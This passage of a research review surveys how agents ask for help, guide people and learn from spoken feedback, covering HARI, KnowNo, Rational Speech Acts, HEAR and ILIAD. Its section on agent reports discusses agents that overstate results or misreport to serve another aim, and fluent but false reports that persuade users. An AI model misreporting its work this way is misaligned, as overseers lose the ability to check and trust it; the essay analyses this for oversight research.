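| Learned requests, with an assistant who ignores what the agent asked | 81.1 | 71.2 | 16.1 |
| Learned requests, with every subgoal carried out perfectly | 94.3 | 95.1 | 92.6 |

In new houses, an agent that had learned to ask for help did almost seven times as well as an agent without help, but it still failed four out of five errands.

Some of that gain came from having any help at all. The agent that asked about the goal first and then made its other requests at random moments during the errand reached 12.7% in new houses, 9.7 points more than the agent without help. The agent with the learned intention policy gained another 7.1 points. Better-placed requests may not explain all of this, because the learned policy also decides when to finish, whereas the execution policy decides that in the random version. Part of the gain may therefore have come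 from better stopping.

Whether the assistant answered the agent's actual question mattered less. When the assistant replaced each request with a randomly chosen one, success fell by only 3.7 points in new houses and 7 points for new objects. These drops probably understate the value of answering the right question, because the random choice matched the agent's request one time in three. The agent had also trained with this assistant and compensated by making 6.9 requests per errand instead of 4.8.

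How well the agent acted on the answer made the largest difference. When the researchers made the agent walk perfectly to each subgoal, its success rate in new houses rose from 19.8% to 92.6%. The assistant gave enough information to solve almost every errand, but the agent couldn't reliably reach a place three moves away in an unfamiliar house. HANNA had shown a similar gap. Its agent would have succeeded 79.0% of the time in new houses if it had followed every instruction perfectly.

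The agent with the 92.6% result also asked for help more often. It requested 6.3 subgoals per 7.3 moves, so the assistant was practically steering it, while the ordinary agent requested 1.7 subgoals per 11.1 moves. An agent gains more from asking for directions when it is better at acting on them.

The agent also learned to ask for things in a sensible order. It asked about the goal once, at the start. It asked about its own location less and less often as it went along, and it asked for most of its subgoals in the middle, after trying by itself. In new houses it asked for about 3.5 times as many subgoals as when only the object was new. This fits the second row of the table, where full descriptions work very well in a house the agent knows, but the agent needs directions in a new one.

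The paper reports that requests make up a quarter of the agent's actions. Its table lists 4.8 requests and 11.1 moves per errand, so requests are 30% of the listed actions. The table leaves out the "finish" action. If the agent used it once for each subgoal and once for the main goal, the share would fall to about 26%.

A deeper stack, which let the agent ask for a subgoal of a subgoal, raised its success rate in new houses from 21.6% to 33.5%. These houses were a separate set that the researchers used for development. But for new starting rooms, the success rate fell from 86.9% to 83.2%, while an agent that couldn't ask for subgoals at all reached 92.2%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the agent overestimated the value of subgoals and asked for more than it needed.

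The experiments measured only whether the agent reached its destination. A wrong turn in these houses does no damage, so the experiments did not test the part of Nguyen's argument about safety.

### Assistants who tire or make mistakes

HARI's assistant is always available and knows the agent's location, the right spot and the best route between them. HANNA's helpers were harder to find and knew less, so HARI, the later system, is less realistic in this respect.

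In more recent simulations, the person helping the agent is less reliable. *ESearch-R1* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to handle vague requests such as "find the cup" in rooms with several cups. The agent could ask, consult its memory of earlier observations or go and look. Walking carried a larger penalty than asking, and using memory carried almost no penalty. The penalty grew with each further question, and the simulated person became less likely to give a useful answer. Reinforcement learning with separate penalties for walking and for using the person's attention cut the total penalty by about half compared with standard agents, and raised the success rate.

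HARI's assistant also always knows where the agent is. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), by contrast, a language model simulates a user who can't see through the robot's camera. The user names the object only after the robot reports seeing it, so the robot has to share what it sees to get the information it needs.

In the simulation in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), a robot arm had failed at a task, and an agent had to diagnose the failure before choosing a repair. The agent could ask a scripted person, who was right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. The penalty was 1 for a correct repair, 10 more for a wrong one, and 3 for a question. With these penalties, an agent should ask first if its own diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time.

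In a test of six vision-language models, which take images and text as input, none did better from the camera images alone than always guessing the most common cause. For the four models with enough data on asking, one answer from the person raised accuracy to between 70% and 81%, close to the person's reliability. But the models asked about as often when a question cost four times as much.

Sometimes the robot didn't need a person. When an object slipped from the gripper, a simple classifier could identify the cause 99% of the time from the robot's force measurements, while the best image-based classifier managed 55%. Four of the six models beat the guessing baseline once they received those measurements as ten lines of text. HARI has no separate request for information already available from the agent's own hardware.

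An agent that accepts answers from a fallible person also has to decide when to disregard them. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) addresses this problem and notes that research on correcting robots usually assumes the corrections are useful.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had found, so they couldn't watch it all the time. The robot had learned in simulation to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make after a person stepped in. It tended to send an alert when the first prediction was low and the second was high.

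In ten-minute sessions, the robot explored 678 square metres on average with these alerts, 596 with alerts triggered by fixed rules (such as 12 seconds without movement) and 569 with none. The learned policy sent about 11 alerts per session, compared with 17 under the fixed rules, and participants reported the lowest workload with it. Their trust in the robot didn't differ significantly. This is good evidence that a robot can learn when to interrupt a busy person. As in VNLA, though, the robot chose only whether to send an alert, not what kind of help to request.

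### Questions in words

HARI's three requests cover a lot of navigation, but "tell me about the goal" is an imprecise way to find out which of five cups someone wants. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a model to write its own questions, such as "Is it on the kitchen counter?" This made learning harder, because few possible sentences are useful questions, while HARI's agent could find a useful request among three by trial and error. When the researchers rewarded only progress on the task, the model did little better than chance. They then had a language model with full knowledge of the simulated house work out good sequences of questions, and rewarded the agent for following them. The agent trained this way beat every alternative, including GPT-4o, by 40.3% in new scenes and 19.1% on new combinations of ambiguities.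 To keep the answers reliable, the researchers limited the agent to questions about an object's appearance, location or size, and the simulated person could answer only yes or no.

*SpeakRL* (2025) applies a similar idea to text conversations, using a language model to judge the quality of each question. But being able to phrase a question is of little use to an agent that doesn't notice the ambiguity. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) reports that agents answering questions about their surroundings fail to recognise ambiguous ones, and that larger models and further training brought only superficial gains.

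*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that draws its questions from a list of the robot's options. In one example, a robot has to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each a probability. KnowNo then removes the improbable options. If one is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks the person to choose.

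The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of options with a known error rate. The researchers first collect N example situations and label the right step in each. They score each example as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right step. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate they are willing to accept. If this score is q, the robot keeps every option in a new situation that has a probability of at least 1 − q.

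With 400 examples and an accepted error rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. Suppose it is 0.8. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2, so it would ask about the bowls if the model gave 0.55 to the plastic one and 0.3 to the metal one. If new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, the right step is in the set with a probability of at least 1 − ε, or 85%. (Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter, so that they can be 99% confident that the guarantee holds for the particular examples they collected.)

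This partly solves the problem of overconfidence, because the guarantee doesn't depend on accurate probabilities. If the model is often confidently wrong in the examples, q rises and the robot asks more. Switching to GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the last two options in the list, raised the share of situations where the robot needed help from 67% to 86%, but the system still met its target.

KnowNo limits how often confident mistakes happen on average, and only in homes like those in the examples. It also treats all mistakes as equal, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a toy in the wrong place. The guarantee assumes the person answers faithfully, the robot has correctly identified the objects around it, and the robot can carry out the step it chooses.

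On a real robot arm that sorted toy food, KnowNo completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. It needed help in 92% of trials.

### Carrying out the answer

Much of the later work avoids the difficulty that limited HARI in new houses. Ramrakhya and colleagues gave their agent 116 ready-made skills that always work, such as picking up a named object. Zhou and colleagues used a reliable route planner for all movement. Their agents learned to find out what a person wants, but the tests could not show whether a robot could carry it out.

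The gap reappears on real hardware. When Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, it chose the right plan in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) uses one model to resolve unclear instructions through dialogue and another to control a robot's movements, and tests them together on 11 real-world tasks.

Jiang and colleagues made the answers easier to use by having participants reply to alerts by placing a waypoint on a map, which the robot's navigation software could already follow. Even so, only 63% of the learned alerts led to a person stepping in and the robot then making measurable progress.

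## Giving help that people can understand and check

So far the agent has been the one that lacks information, but often the person does. The robot has found the rice cooker and has to tell a guest where it is, or a coding agent has spent two hours changing a program and its user wants to know what it did. The agent then has the speaker problem of finding words that the person will turn into the right action, and the person has the listener problem. She also needs a way to check whether the agent is right, because she hasn't seen everything it saw.

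### Choosing words by predicting the listener

The example of the two pots by the sink used the Rational Speech Acts model informally. Goodman and Frank set it out in three layers in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*. Here, w is what the speaker has in mind, u is what she says, and ∝ means "in proportion to".

- A literal listener rules out whatever the words don't fit: P_Lit(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise.
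- A speaker picks words that would help this literal listener: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α log P_Lit(w | u)).
- A listener who reasons about the speaker works backwards from her choice: P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) P(w).

α measures how strongly the speaker favours the most helpful words. In both the pots example and the next one, α is 1, so the speaker chooses u with probability proportional to P_Lit(w | u).

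Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table. The speaker is equally likely to want any of them and may say one word. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 1/2. The word "circle" would settle the matter, as would "green", while "square" leaves two objects. The speaker therefore chooses her word with these probabilities:

| She wants | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
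|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A listener who reasons about the speaker compares the two entries under "blue". He gives the square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 and the circle 0.4, because a speaker who wanted the circle would probably have said "circle". If α were 4, the square's probability would be 0.89.

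The model can also subtract a penalty for words that are long or hard to say. If "circle" were awkward enough to halve its weight, a speaker who wanted the circle would say "blue" half the time, and a listener who heard "blue" would again consider both objects equally likely.

People reason roughly like this. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank describe, participants saw a few geometric shapes and divided $100 in bets among the things a speaker might mean. Their average bets closely matched the model. Most people seem to stop at about this depth. In games that need further rounds of "she thinks that I think", participants have tended to do no better than chance, although about 15% of people in one study succeeded.

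However, the model describes what listeners assume about speakers, and Goodman and Frank allow that the assumption may be optimistic. This matters when the speaker is a machine, because a robot that picks any true word at random is equally likely to say "blue" for either blue object. A person who takes the word as a hint towards the square is wrong to do so.

### Language models as bounded pragmatic speakers

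Nobody can score every possible English sentence the way the table scores four words. Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, describes a speaker with limited computing power who splits the work. A base speaker proposes a few plausible sentences, and a model of the listener predicts what each one would convey. If z* is the meaning to get across and c is the context, this speaker chooses a sentence u in proportion to

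S_base(u | z*, c) × L(z* | u, c).

Suppose a robot is directing a guest to a bedroom. Its base speaker assigns a probability of 0.75 to "turn left" and 0.25 to "turn left at the piano". Its model of the guest predicts that she would find the room 20% of the time with the short version and 90% with the long one. The robot multiplies the two probabilities for each instruction, which gives 0.15 and 0.225, and chooses between the instructions in proportion to these products. It therefore mentions the piano with a probability of 0.6.

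Nguyen shows that any language model fits this description if the same model does both jobs, proposing sentences and predicting how a listener would interpret them, because squaring its probabilities doesn't change which sentence is most probable. This holds for any probability distribution, so it doesn't show that language models think about their listeners. The description is more useful for distinguishing two faults that look the same from outside. A model may have failed to generate the good sentence, or it may have generated it but wrongly predicted how a listener would interpret it.

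The fit is less trivial after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward function R(u) to predict people's ratings. They then adjust the language model to earn a high average reward, minus β times a measure of how far it has drifted from the original model S₀. The ideal result of this training gives each sentence a probability in proportion to

S₀(u) × exp(R(u) / β),

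which has the same form as before. The original model is the base speaker, and the reward function stands in for the listener.

Nguyen considers a reward function a poor stand-in for a listener. It predicts how well a sentence serves the intended meaning, but not which other meanings a listener might take from it. If a summary has a predicted score of 6 out of 10, the score doesn't show whether the summary should be shorter, more faithful or both. Nguyen grants that models can instead learn to reason about such things by imitating written records of people's thinking. Ratings also capture only an immediate judgement. A rater who reads a recipe doesn't cook and eat the dish, so the score doesn't reflect whether it is poisonous. Nguyen would like to replace the reward function with a model of the physical and social world.

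He assumes that a high rating means the model got the right meaning across. But a rater who can't tell that a clear answer is wrong may also give it a high score.

### Directions for people to follow

In *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023) used the two-part description to find which part was failing. They gave language models a route through a photographed house, had them write directions in English, and asked people to follow them in a simulator.

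They then replaced one part at a time with a human. In one test, the model chose from a list of candidates that always included directions written by a person. This raised its score by only 1.2 to 6.7 points on a 100-point measure of how closely the walkers kept to the intended route. In the other test, the model wrote the candidates and people chose among them, which raised the score by 25.8 to 35.2 points. The models were already generating good directions but were poor at selecting them.

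The researchers therefore gave the models a better simulated listener, using existing navigation agents, which are programs trained to follow written directions. The speaker model writes several candidate sets of directions, the agents try to follow each one, and the speaker gives the person the set that brought the agents closest to the intended route. This change raised the success rate in guiding real people by 11% and narrowed the gap between the models and human direction-writers by 36%. Zhao's thesis proposal, *Methods for Improving the Communication Efficacy of Language Models* (2025), reports that using several simulated listeners together helped.

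Most of the gap remained, partly because the stand-ins had learned from directions written by people but had to judge directions written by machines, which can be quite different. A stand-in may easily follow a sentence that would confuse a guest, or get lost on one that she would find easy.

### Marking what may be wrong

Another approach is to leave the mistakes in and point them out. *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors* (Zhao, Khanh and Daumé, 2024) found errors in 67.5% of 40 sets of machine-written directions. (Khanh is Nguyen, with his names in a different order.) About a fifth of the phrases that named an object or a direction were wrong.

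Their system, HEAR, uses two models that take both the directions and pictures of the route. One estimates whether a phrase matches the route. The other estimates whether a wrong phrase should be replaced, as when the door is on the left and not the right, or deleted, as when there is no second hallway. To train the models, the researchers planted errors in directions written by people, for instance by swapping rooms or inserting a sentence from elsewhere. HEAR then ranks possible corrections, about 48 for a room or an object and six for a direction. In tests, its top three included the right correction 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice.

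Zhao and colleagues limited what HEAR shows people. It highlights at most three phrases and shows suggested corrections only when someone clicks on a highlight. It shows no percentages, because the model's probabilities may be wrong and people interpret the same figure differently.

The researchers recruited 80 people online and compared five versions of the system on 18 routes. Five people walked each route with each version, for a total of 90 walks per version. A walk succeeded if it ended within three metres of the right spot. Everyone knew the directions might contain errors. The table gives the change in success rate and the walkers' average confidence, rated from 1 to 5, that they had followed the intended path.

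| What people saw | Change in success rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Directions only | – | 3.8 |
| HEAR's highlights | +6.7 points | 3.9 |
| HEAR's highlights and corrections | +8.9 points | 4.2 |
| The researchers' own highlights | +12.2 points | 3.8 |
| The researchers' own highlights and corrections | +18.9 points | 4.1 |

The paper's headline figure is a 13% relative increase in success, a gain of 8.9 percentage points from roughly 68%. The highlights accounted for nearly all of the 29% reduction in final distance from the goal.

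With only 90 walks per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points if we treat the walks as independent, so HEAR's gain in success could be luck. The gain from the researchers' own highlights and corrections is much harder to attribute to chance. These results suggest that accurately marking errors helps people, and that HEAR's marks are accurate enough to help somewhat.

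People could also press a button to check whether they had reached the right place. They pressed it more often when they had highlights and corrections, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that people were less likely to give up when they had a few definite alternatives to try. The gain must then depend partly on being able to check the result. A guest looking for a bedroom can usually see whether she has found it, but someone who asks an agent about tax law may not find out for a year that the answer was wrong.

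### Better decisions or more confidence

The table is also relevant to a more general worry, that richer explanations make people more confident without making them more often right. Success and confidence didn't rise together. When HEAR added corrections to its highlights, success rose by only 2.2 points, but confidence rose by 0.3. The researchers' own highlights raised success by 12.2 points and didn't change confidence. People using HEAR's corrections were the most confident, although those with the researchers' corrections succeeded 10 points more often.

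HEAR's extra information also sometimes misled people. On one route, HEAR highlighted a correct phrase and suggested deleting it. A walker who saw only the highlight still reached the goal, but another who also saw the suggestion apparently took it as confirmation that the phrase was wrong and went the other way.

Zhao and colleagues contrast their result with a well-known 2021 study, which found that AI-generated explanations did not help people and AI together outperform either alone. The two findings are compatible. The HEAR experiment tested something easier, because it didn't compare the pair with a person or a program working alone. It also gave people a different kind of help. An explanation that supports an answer gives people a reason to accept it even if it is wrong, while a highlight shows them where to be suspicious and a correction gives them something else to try.

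An explanation may also differ from the model's real reasons. Zhao tested model-written explanations for a kind of consistency that any faithful explanation must have, and over 62% failed. Training models on this measure made their explanations more consistent and more faithful. But a person reading an ordinary explanation can't easily run this test, so the explanation may well persuade her more than it should.

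This is not much evidence for either answer, but it fits Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's rule for messages between robots, which is that information is valuable when it leads the listener to act differently. "This left turn may be wrong, try going straight" is more likely to do that than a paragraph on why the agent chose the left turn.

### Warnings for someone who is busy

HEAR's users had one route to think about and could take their time. In *Planning Ahead with RSA*, Das, Duff and colleagues (2025) consider an operator who oversees several firefighting drones and can't take in two warnings at once. They presented the work in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on software agents.

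In the simulation, each of four drones has six readings, such as battery level, altitude and wind speed. Over seven time steps, between two and four of the 24 readings become critical. The agent can send a full message like "Drone 4 battery level is low" (three steps), name only the reading, as in "battery" (two steps), beep (one step), or stay silent. It can't send a message while another is running.

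A short message is ambiguous, and the agent uses the Rational Speech Acts model to predict what the operator will make of it. If she already suspects that drone 4 is low on power, "battery" is enough. If she doesn't, she has four drones to choose from. The prediction gives a number a, the share of her attention that goes to a particular reading. The probability she gives to that reading's true value then changes from b to

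a + (1 − a) b.

If she gave the true battery level a probability of 0.2 and the message draws half her attention to it, her new probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The agent's score is the sum of these probabilities over all critical readings and time steps. The agent looks for the sequence of messages with the highest score.

In one trial, drone 1's battery became critical first, then drone 2's rotor, altitude and distance from a no-fly zone, each one step apart. The operator had a better idea of the battery and altitude problems than of the other two. A simpler agent, which assumed nothing about her knowledge and didn't plan ahead, sent full messages about drone 1's battery and drone 2's altitude and had time left only for a beep. The full version of the agent sent "battery", then the complete warning about drone 2's rotor, then "altitude". It scored 19.08, compared with 13.74 for the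 simpler agent.

Across 800 trials, the full version scored higher than agents that lacked planning, knowledge of the operator or both. Its lead was largest when many problems arose close together. It was also the only version that clearly reached problems the operator didn't know about sooner than problems she already knew about. Sometimes it warned her about a reading that was about to become critical, which left time for the next problem and made a later beep easier to interpret.

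No people took part, though, and the agent knew in advance what every reading would do and what the operator believed. It also searched all the permitted sequences for the one with the highest score, so it was almost bound to score at least as well as agents that searched less or assumed a generic operator. The results therefore show more about when planning matters than about how much it would help in a real control room. If the agent is wrong about what the operator knows, a message as short as "battery" tells her almost nothing about which drone to save. Jiang and colleagues tested the Spot robot's alerts on twenty real supervisors, which is better evidence that timing helps, but that robot could not choose its wording.

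### Clear reports and truthful ones

Directions and drone warnings each concern one kind of fact, but a general-purpose agent has much more to communicate. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues list twelve problems, drawn from earlier research and their experience building agents at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI.

- Five concern what the agent has to convey: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it caused side effects, and whether it achieved the goal.
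- Three concern what the person has to convey: what the agent should achieve, which preferences it should respect, and what it should do differently next time.
- Four apply in both directions: how to help the person verify the agent's behaviour, how to keep that behaviour consistent, how much detail to give, and which past interactions to take into account.

Fluent language helps least with verification. An agent that reports "I fixed the bug" may have done so in a way that breaks older versions of the program, forgotten to update the tests, opened a security hole or removed an unrelated feature. The report reads the same in every case. Bansal and colleagues add that checking has to go both ways. A user who has said that the fix must work with older versions still needs to see that the agent understood her. They list where communication can fail but don't measure how often it does.

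A more pessimistic argument from 2026 is that agents now communicate much worse than they act, and that this makes them harder to oversee. The evidence comes mostly from people's own sessions with coding agents. The agents invent labels for parts of a program and use them without explanation. They call the same file a "report" in one line and a "deliverable" in the next. They also write as though the reader had followed every step. For example, they report that all eight stages of a program now run, which puzzles a reader who didn't know that only the first stage ran before.

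Training may be partly responsible for agents leaving essential facts out of their messages. When another model grades an agent's work, it often has the complete record of the session, so leaving those facts out doesn't lower the agent's grade. Agents also get a lot of practice writing for other agents.

Articulacy, the ability to express something precisely and readably, is different from truthfulness, the disposition to report accurately what the agent found. An untruthful agent may overstate its results, not bother to look again when it is unsure, or misreport something to serve another aim. Muddled and untruthful reports can leave the user with the same false belief, but they need different remedies.

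Articulacy is supposed to help oversight in several ways. People will increasingly depend on agents to tell them what other agents are doing, and they can't act on reports they can't follow. Readable reports should also put off the day when human checking becomes the slowest step in some kind of work and people stop doing it. (They may change who ought to make a decision too, since the person then knows more of what the agent knows.)

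Clear writing would also make dishonesty easier to spot. Suppose 10 reports in 100 mislead the user, 8 because the agent wrote badly and 2 because it was untruthful. A misleading report then has a one in five chance of being untruthful. If better writing removes 7 of the 8 badly written reports, that chance rises to two in three.

That calculation assumes that the number of untruthful reports stays the same and that users still notice them, but neither is certain. An agent that writes well can clearly state a falsehood that the user wants to hear, and its skill makes it more persuasive. Unclear writing may also prove easy to fix. Some users get much better reports by asking for plain English or having the agent read a style guide before it writes, and more capable models may not need to be prompted.

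The proposed remedy is a public test of articulacy, in which graders score technical writing against detailed criteria. This would reward clarity, but graders might not notice when a clear report is false. It would be cheaper to have a strong model explain things to a weak one and measure how well the weak one performs. However, weak models and uninformed people misunderstand different things, just as the stand-ins for human walkers used in 2023 did not reliably predict how people would interpret machine-written directions. Having real people act on the explanations is slower and more expensive, but it catches both unclear and false ones. For example, clear but false directions lead people to the wrong room, which exposes the error as long as somebody knows the right room.

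## Learning from what people say, beyond scores and demonstrations

If a resident tells HARI's agent on Monday that the rice cooker is next to the sink, she has to tell it again on Tuesday, because her answer changes the goal description for one errand but not the execution policy. Teaching the agent is worth her while only if it updates its policy or stores what she said. How much it can learn depends partly on the form of her feedback.

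### One mistake, four kinds of feedback

Suppose someone tells a robot to turn right and walk to the kitchen, and it turns right and walks to the bedroom.

| Feedback | Example | What the robot learns | What the teacher must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 out of 1 | The attempt failed | Recognise success |
| Demonstration | The right move at each point the robot reached | What to do at those points | Control the robot |
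| Instruction | "Go back and take the second door" | What to do now | Know the way |
| Description | "You turned right and walked to the bedroom" | Which words fit what it did | Put what it did into words |

The description gives the robot a correct example of turning right and walking to a bedroom, though it doesn't mention the mistake. If later descriptions teach it the word "kitchen", it can combine the two and carry out the original request. A score of 0 teaches it none of this, and may even discourage the right turn, which was correct. *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017) makes the more familiar argument that language helps because a sentence can point to the mistake and suggest how to fix it.

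### What noisy ratings can teach

Scores are easy to collect, so it matters how much a learner can improve from them. Nguyen tested this in the translation study in his dissertation. He trained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English models on correct translations of TED talks. Each model then translated about 165,000 more sentences and received only a simulated rating of each translation as feedback. The ratings came from BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

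With accurate ratings, one pass through the sentences raised the average BLEU score by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese. Nguyen then made the ratings worse in three ways:

- **Coarser.** Six levels worked as well as a continuous scale. Even with only 0 or 1, the models gained at least a point.
- **Harsher or more generous.** In most cases the models kept at least 90% of their gain.
- **More random.** Nguyen matched the noise to real ratings by non-experts, in which a translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. This reduced the gain by about 30%.

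So even quite bad ratings can be useful. But the models first needed training on correct translations, and that training had already included over 95% of the sentences later used with ratings. On new text, models with weak initial training gained 1.6 points for German and 0.9 for Chinese from ratings, compared with 3.9 and 2.3 from another pass through correct translations. Ratings seem better for refining what a model can nearly do than for teaching it something new.

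The simulated raters also had no shared preference for wrong translations. Random errors average out over many ratings, but if most raters prefer a fluent mistranslation to a clumsy correct translation, collecting more ratings only reinforces that preference in the model.

### Turning failures into examples

Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, did without both scores and demonstrations. Their protocol, called ILIAD after the paper's title, repeats four steps:

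1. The agent receives a request, such as to enter the house, go left and stop outside the bathroom.
2. It acts, and at first it ends up somewhere else.
3. A teacher describes what it did: "Walk through the living room and turn left", and so on to a doorway near a pool table.
4. The agent changes its policy to make the same actions more likely if anyone ever requests what the teacher has just described.

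The last step does not use the original request. The agent failed at that request, but it now has a correct example of how to carry out a different one.

The protocol leaves open how the agent should choose its attempts. An agent that wanders at random will mostly hear descriptions of things nobody would ask for. The researchers' algorithm, ADEL, starts from Bayes' rule. If e is a course of action, s the starting point and d a request, then

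P(e | s, d) ∝ P(e | s) × P(d | e).

P(e | s) is how often people want that course of action, and P(d | e) is how often they would describe it in those words. Suppose people describe the route to the kitchen as "go past the table" 60% of the time, and the route to the bedroom that way 20% of the time. If they want the kitchen three times as often as the bedroom, there is a 90% chance that someone who says "go past the table" wants the kitchen. An agent that has practised both routes equally often would put the chance at 75%.

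The teacher's descriptions provide P(d | e), but the agent doesn't know what people usually want. ADEL therefore draws some attempts from a separate exploration policy, which produces sensible behaviour such as routes without collisions or loops. It draws the rest from the agent's current policy for the request. As the current policy improves, its attempts look more like what people ask for, and so do the descriptions it receives.

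The researchers tested ADEL on two problems. In one, an agent had to follow written directions through photographed houses and stop within three metres of the right spot. In the other, it had to edit words on request by writing a regular expression, a short piece of code that describes a pattern in text. For example, when asked to "replace all n with c", it should turn "embolden" into "emboldec". The teacher knew nothing about regular expressions and saw only the words before and after. All agents started with no training.

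| Feedback | Navigation: success | Responses needed to reach 30% | Word editing: success | Responses needed to reach 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 45,000 | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 406,000 | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Pass-or-fail scores | 20.5% | Never | 0% | Never |
| Graded scores | 11.3% | Never | 0% | Never |

The agent learned nearly as much from descriptions as from demonstrations, but it needed five to nine times as many descriptions. It learned poorly from scores, which fits the translation study, since these agents started without any prior training.

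The exploration policy was essential. In a separate comparison, agents that used only their own policy learned almost nothing. Agents that used only the exploration policy reached 29.4% in navigation and 55.7% in word editing, compared with 32.0% and 88.0% for an equal mixture of the two.

Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that descriptions are less work for the teacher overall. A person who can't operate a robot may find it easy to describe a route, while someone with a speech impairment may prefer to steer the robot. Even at ten seconds each, 406,000 descriptions would take one person about 28 forty-hour weeks.

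### What the teacher has to get right

A program trained on human-written requests, rather than a person, gave the feedback in these experiments. It was more careful than most people would be, generating several candidate descriptions and keeping those that led a simulated follower to behave much as the agent had. When the agent came close to the right route, the program gave it a request that a person had written for that route.

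Real people may describe the agent's edits inaccurately. A teacher who sees "embolden" become "emboldec" could say "replace the last letter with c", which would attach the wrong meaning to the agent's code. The researchers reduced this ambiguity by showing the teacher several pairs of words. If "now" also becomes "cow", the rule can't be to replace the last letter.

People may also be inconsistent, which is a problem because ILIAD requires the teacher to describe behaviour in roughly the way people request it. "You went the wrong way" may be accurate, but the agent learns nothing useful from it because nobody asks a robot to go the wrong way. The teacher doesn't have to use words in their dictionary sense, however. If a resident always calls the study "the den", the agent will learn to go there when she asks for the den, but it will have trouble when her guests ask for the study.

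The convergence proof shows how much clear descriptions matter. It concerns a version of ADEL that collects a fresh batch of descriptions in each round before changing its policy. After t rounds, the average of its estimates of P(e | s) differs from the truth by at most

(1/σ) × √(2 ln|A| / t),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and σ measures how well the descriptions distinguish them. (Formally, σ is the smallest singular value of the table of probabilities P(d | e).) Suppose there are two rooms and the teacher names the right one 90% of the time. Then σ is 0.8. If she names the right one only 60% of the time, σ is 0.2, and the agent needs 16 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. If she describes both rooms in the same way, σ is 0 and there is no guarantee at all. The number of actions matters much less, because it enters only through its logarithm.

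The proof also needs several other conditions:

- The agent makes a single decision, or a series of decisions based only on the starting point.
- The teacher's descriptions match people's requests perfectly.
- The model can represent the ideal policy, and each round of training finds the best fit to the data.

Editing a word arguably meets the condition about decisions, but walking through a house doesn't, because the agent sees new things on the way. The theorem also doesn't establish how many descriptions each round requires.

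ADEL treats every description as true, so it has no defence against a teacher who lies. For example, a resident who wanted to keep the robot out of her bedroom could teach it that "bedroom" means the garage.

### When to instruct and when to describe

Other research looks at what a helpful speaker would choose to say. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions with descriptions, but here the descriptions are about what is valuable rather than what the learner did. In the paper's example, a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms whose value depends on their colour and pattern. The guide can give an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red one, or describe the value of one feature, as in "blue is −2".

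In their model, the speaker chooses words by the reward she expects the listener to earn afterwards. If the listener will visit H patches of mushrooms, and the speaker can see only the first, the value of a message is

(1/H) × (reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward in later patches).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an instruction earns 1 in this patch and 0.2 in each later one, because the recommended mushroom is often missing there. A description earns 0.4 in this patch and 0.9 in each later one. A tourist who visits only one patch does better with the instruction, 1 to 0.4. Over two patches, the description earns slightly more per patch on average, 0.65 to 0.6, and over four it earns far more, 0.775 to 0.4. Simulations in an earlier paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), showed the same pattern. When speakers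 could use either kind of message, they used only descriptions once H was above 2.

The researchers then asked people to act as guides. Each of the 99 participants whose data they kept advised 28 tourists, choosing messages from menus. As the model predicts, participants mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only the patch in view and descriptions to those who would go on to other patches.

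A listener can learn more by inferring why the speaker chose a message, as in the Rational Speech Acts model. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking only of the current patch, so the listener shouldn't infer too much from it. Software listeners that took the participants' messages literally earned 0.79 per later patch, while those that also inferred how far ahead the speaker was thinking earned 0.94, out of a possible 1.75. But in the earlier paper's simulations, listeners that overestimated how far ahead the speaker was planning could do worse than literal ones.

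The experiment also offers some evidence on strategic speakers. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should sometimes exaggerate, for example by calling spots +2 when they are worth +1. Participants regularly chose the true description even when the model predicted that exaggerating would earn the tourist more. That is reassuring, but participants had no reason to mislead anyone, unlike a manager who wants an agent to favour her department's requests.

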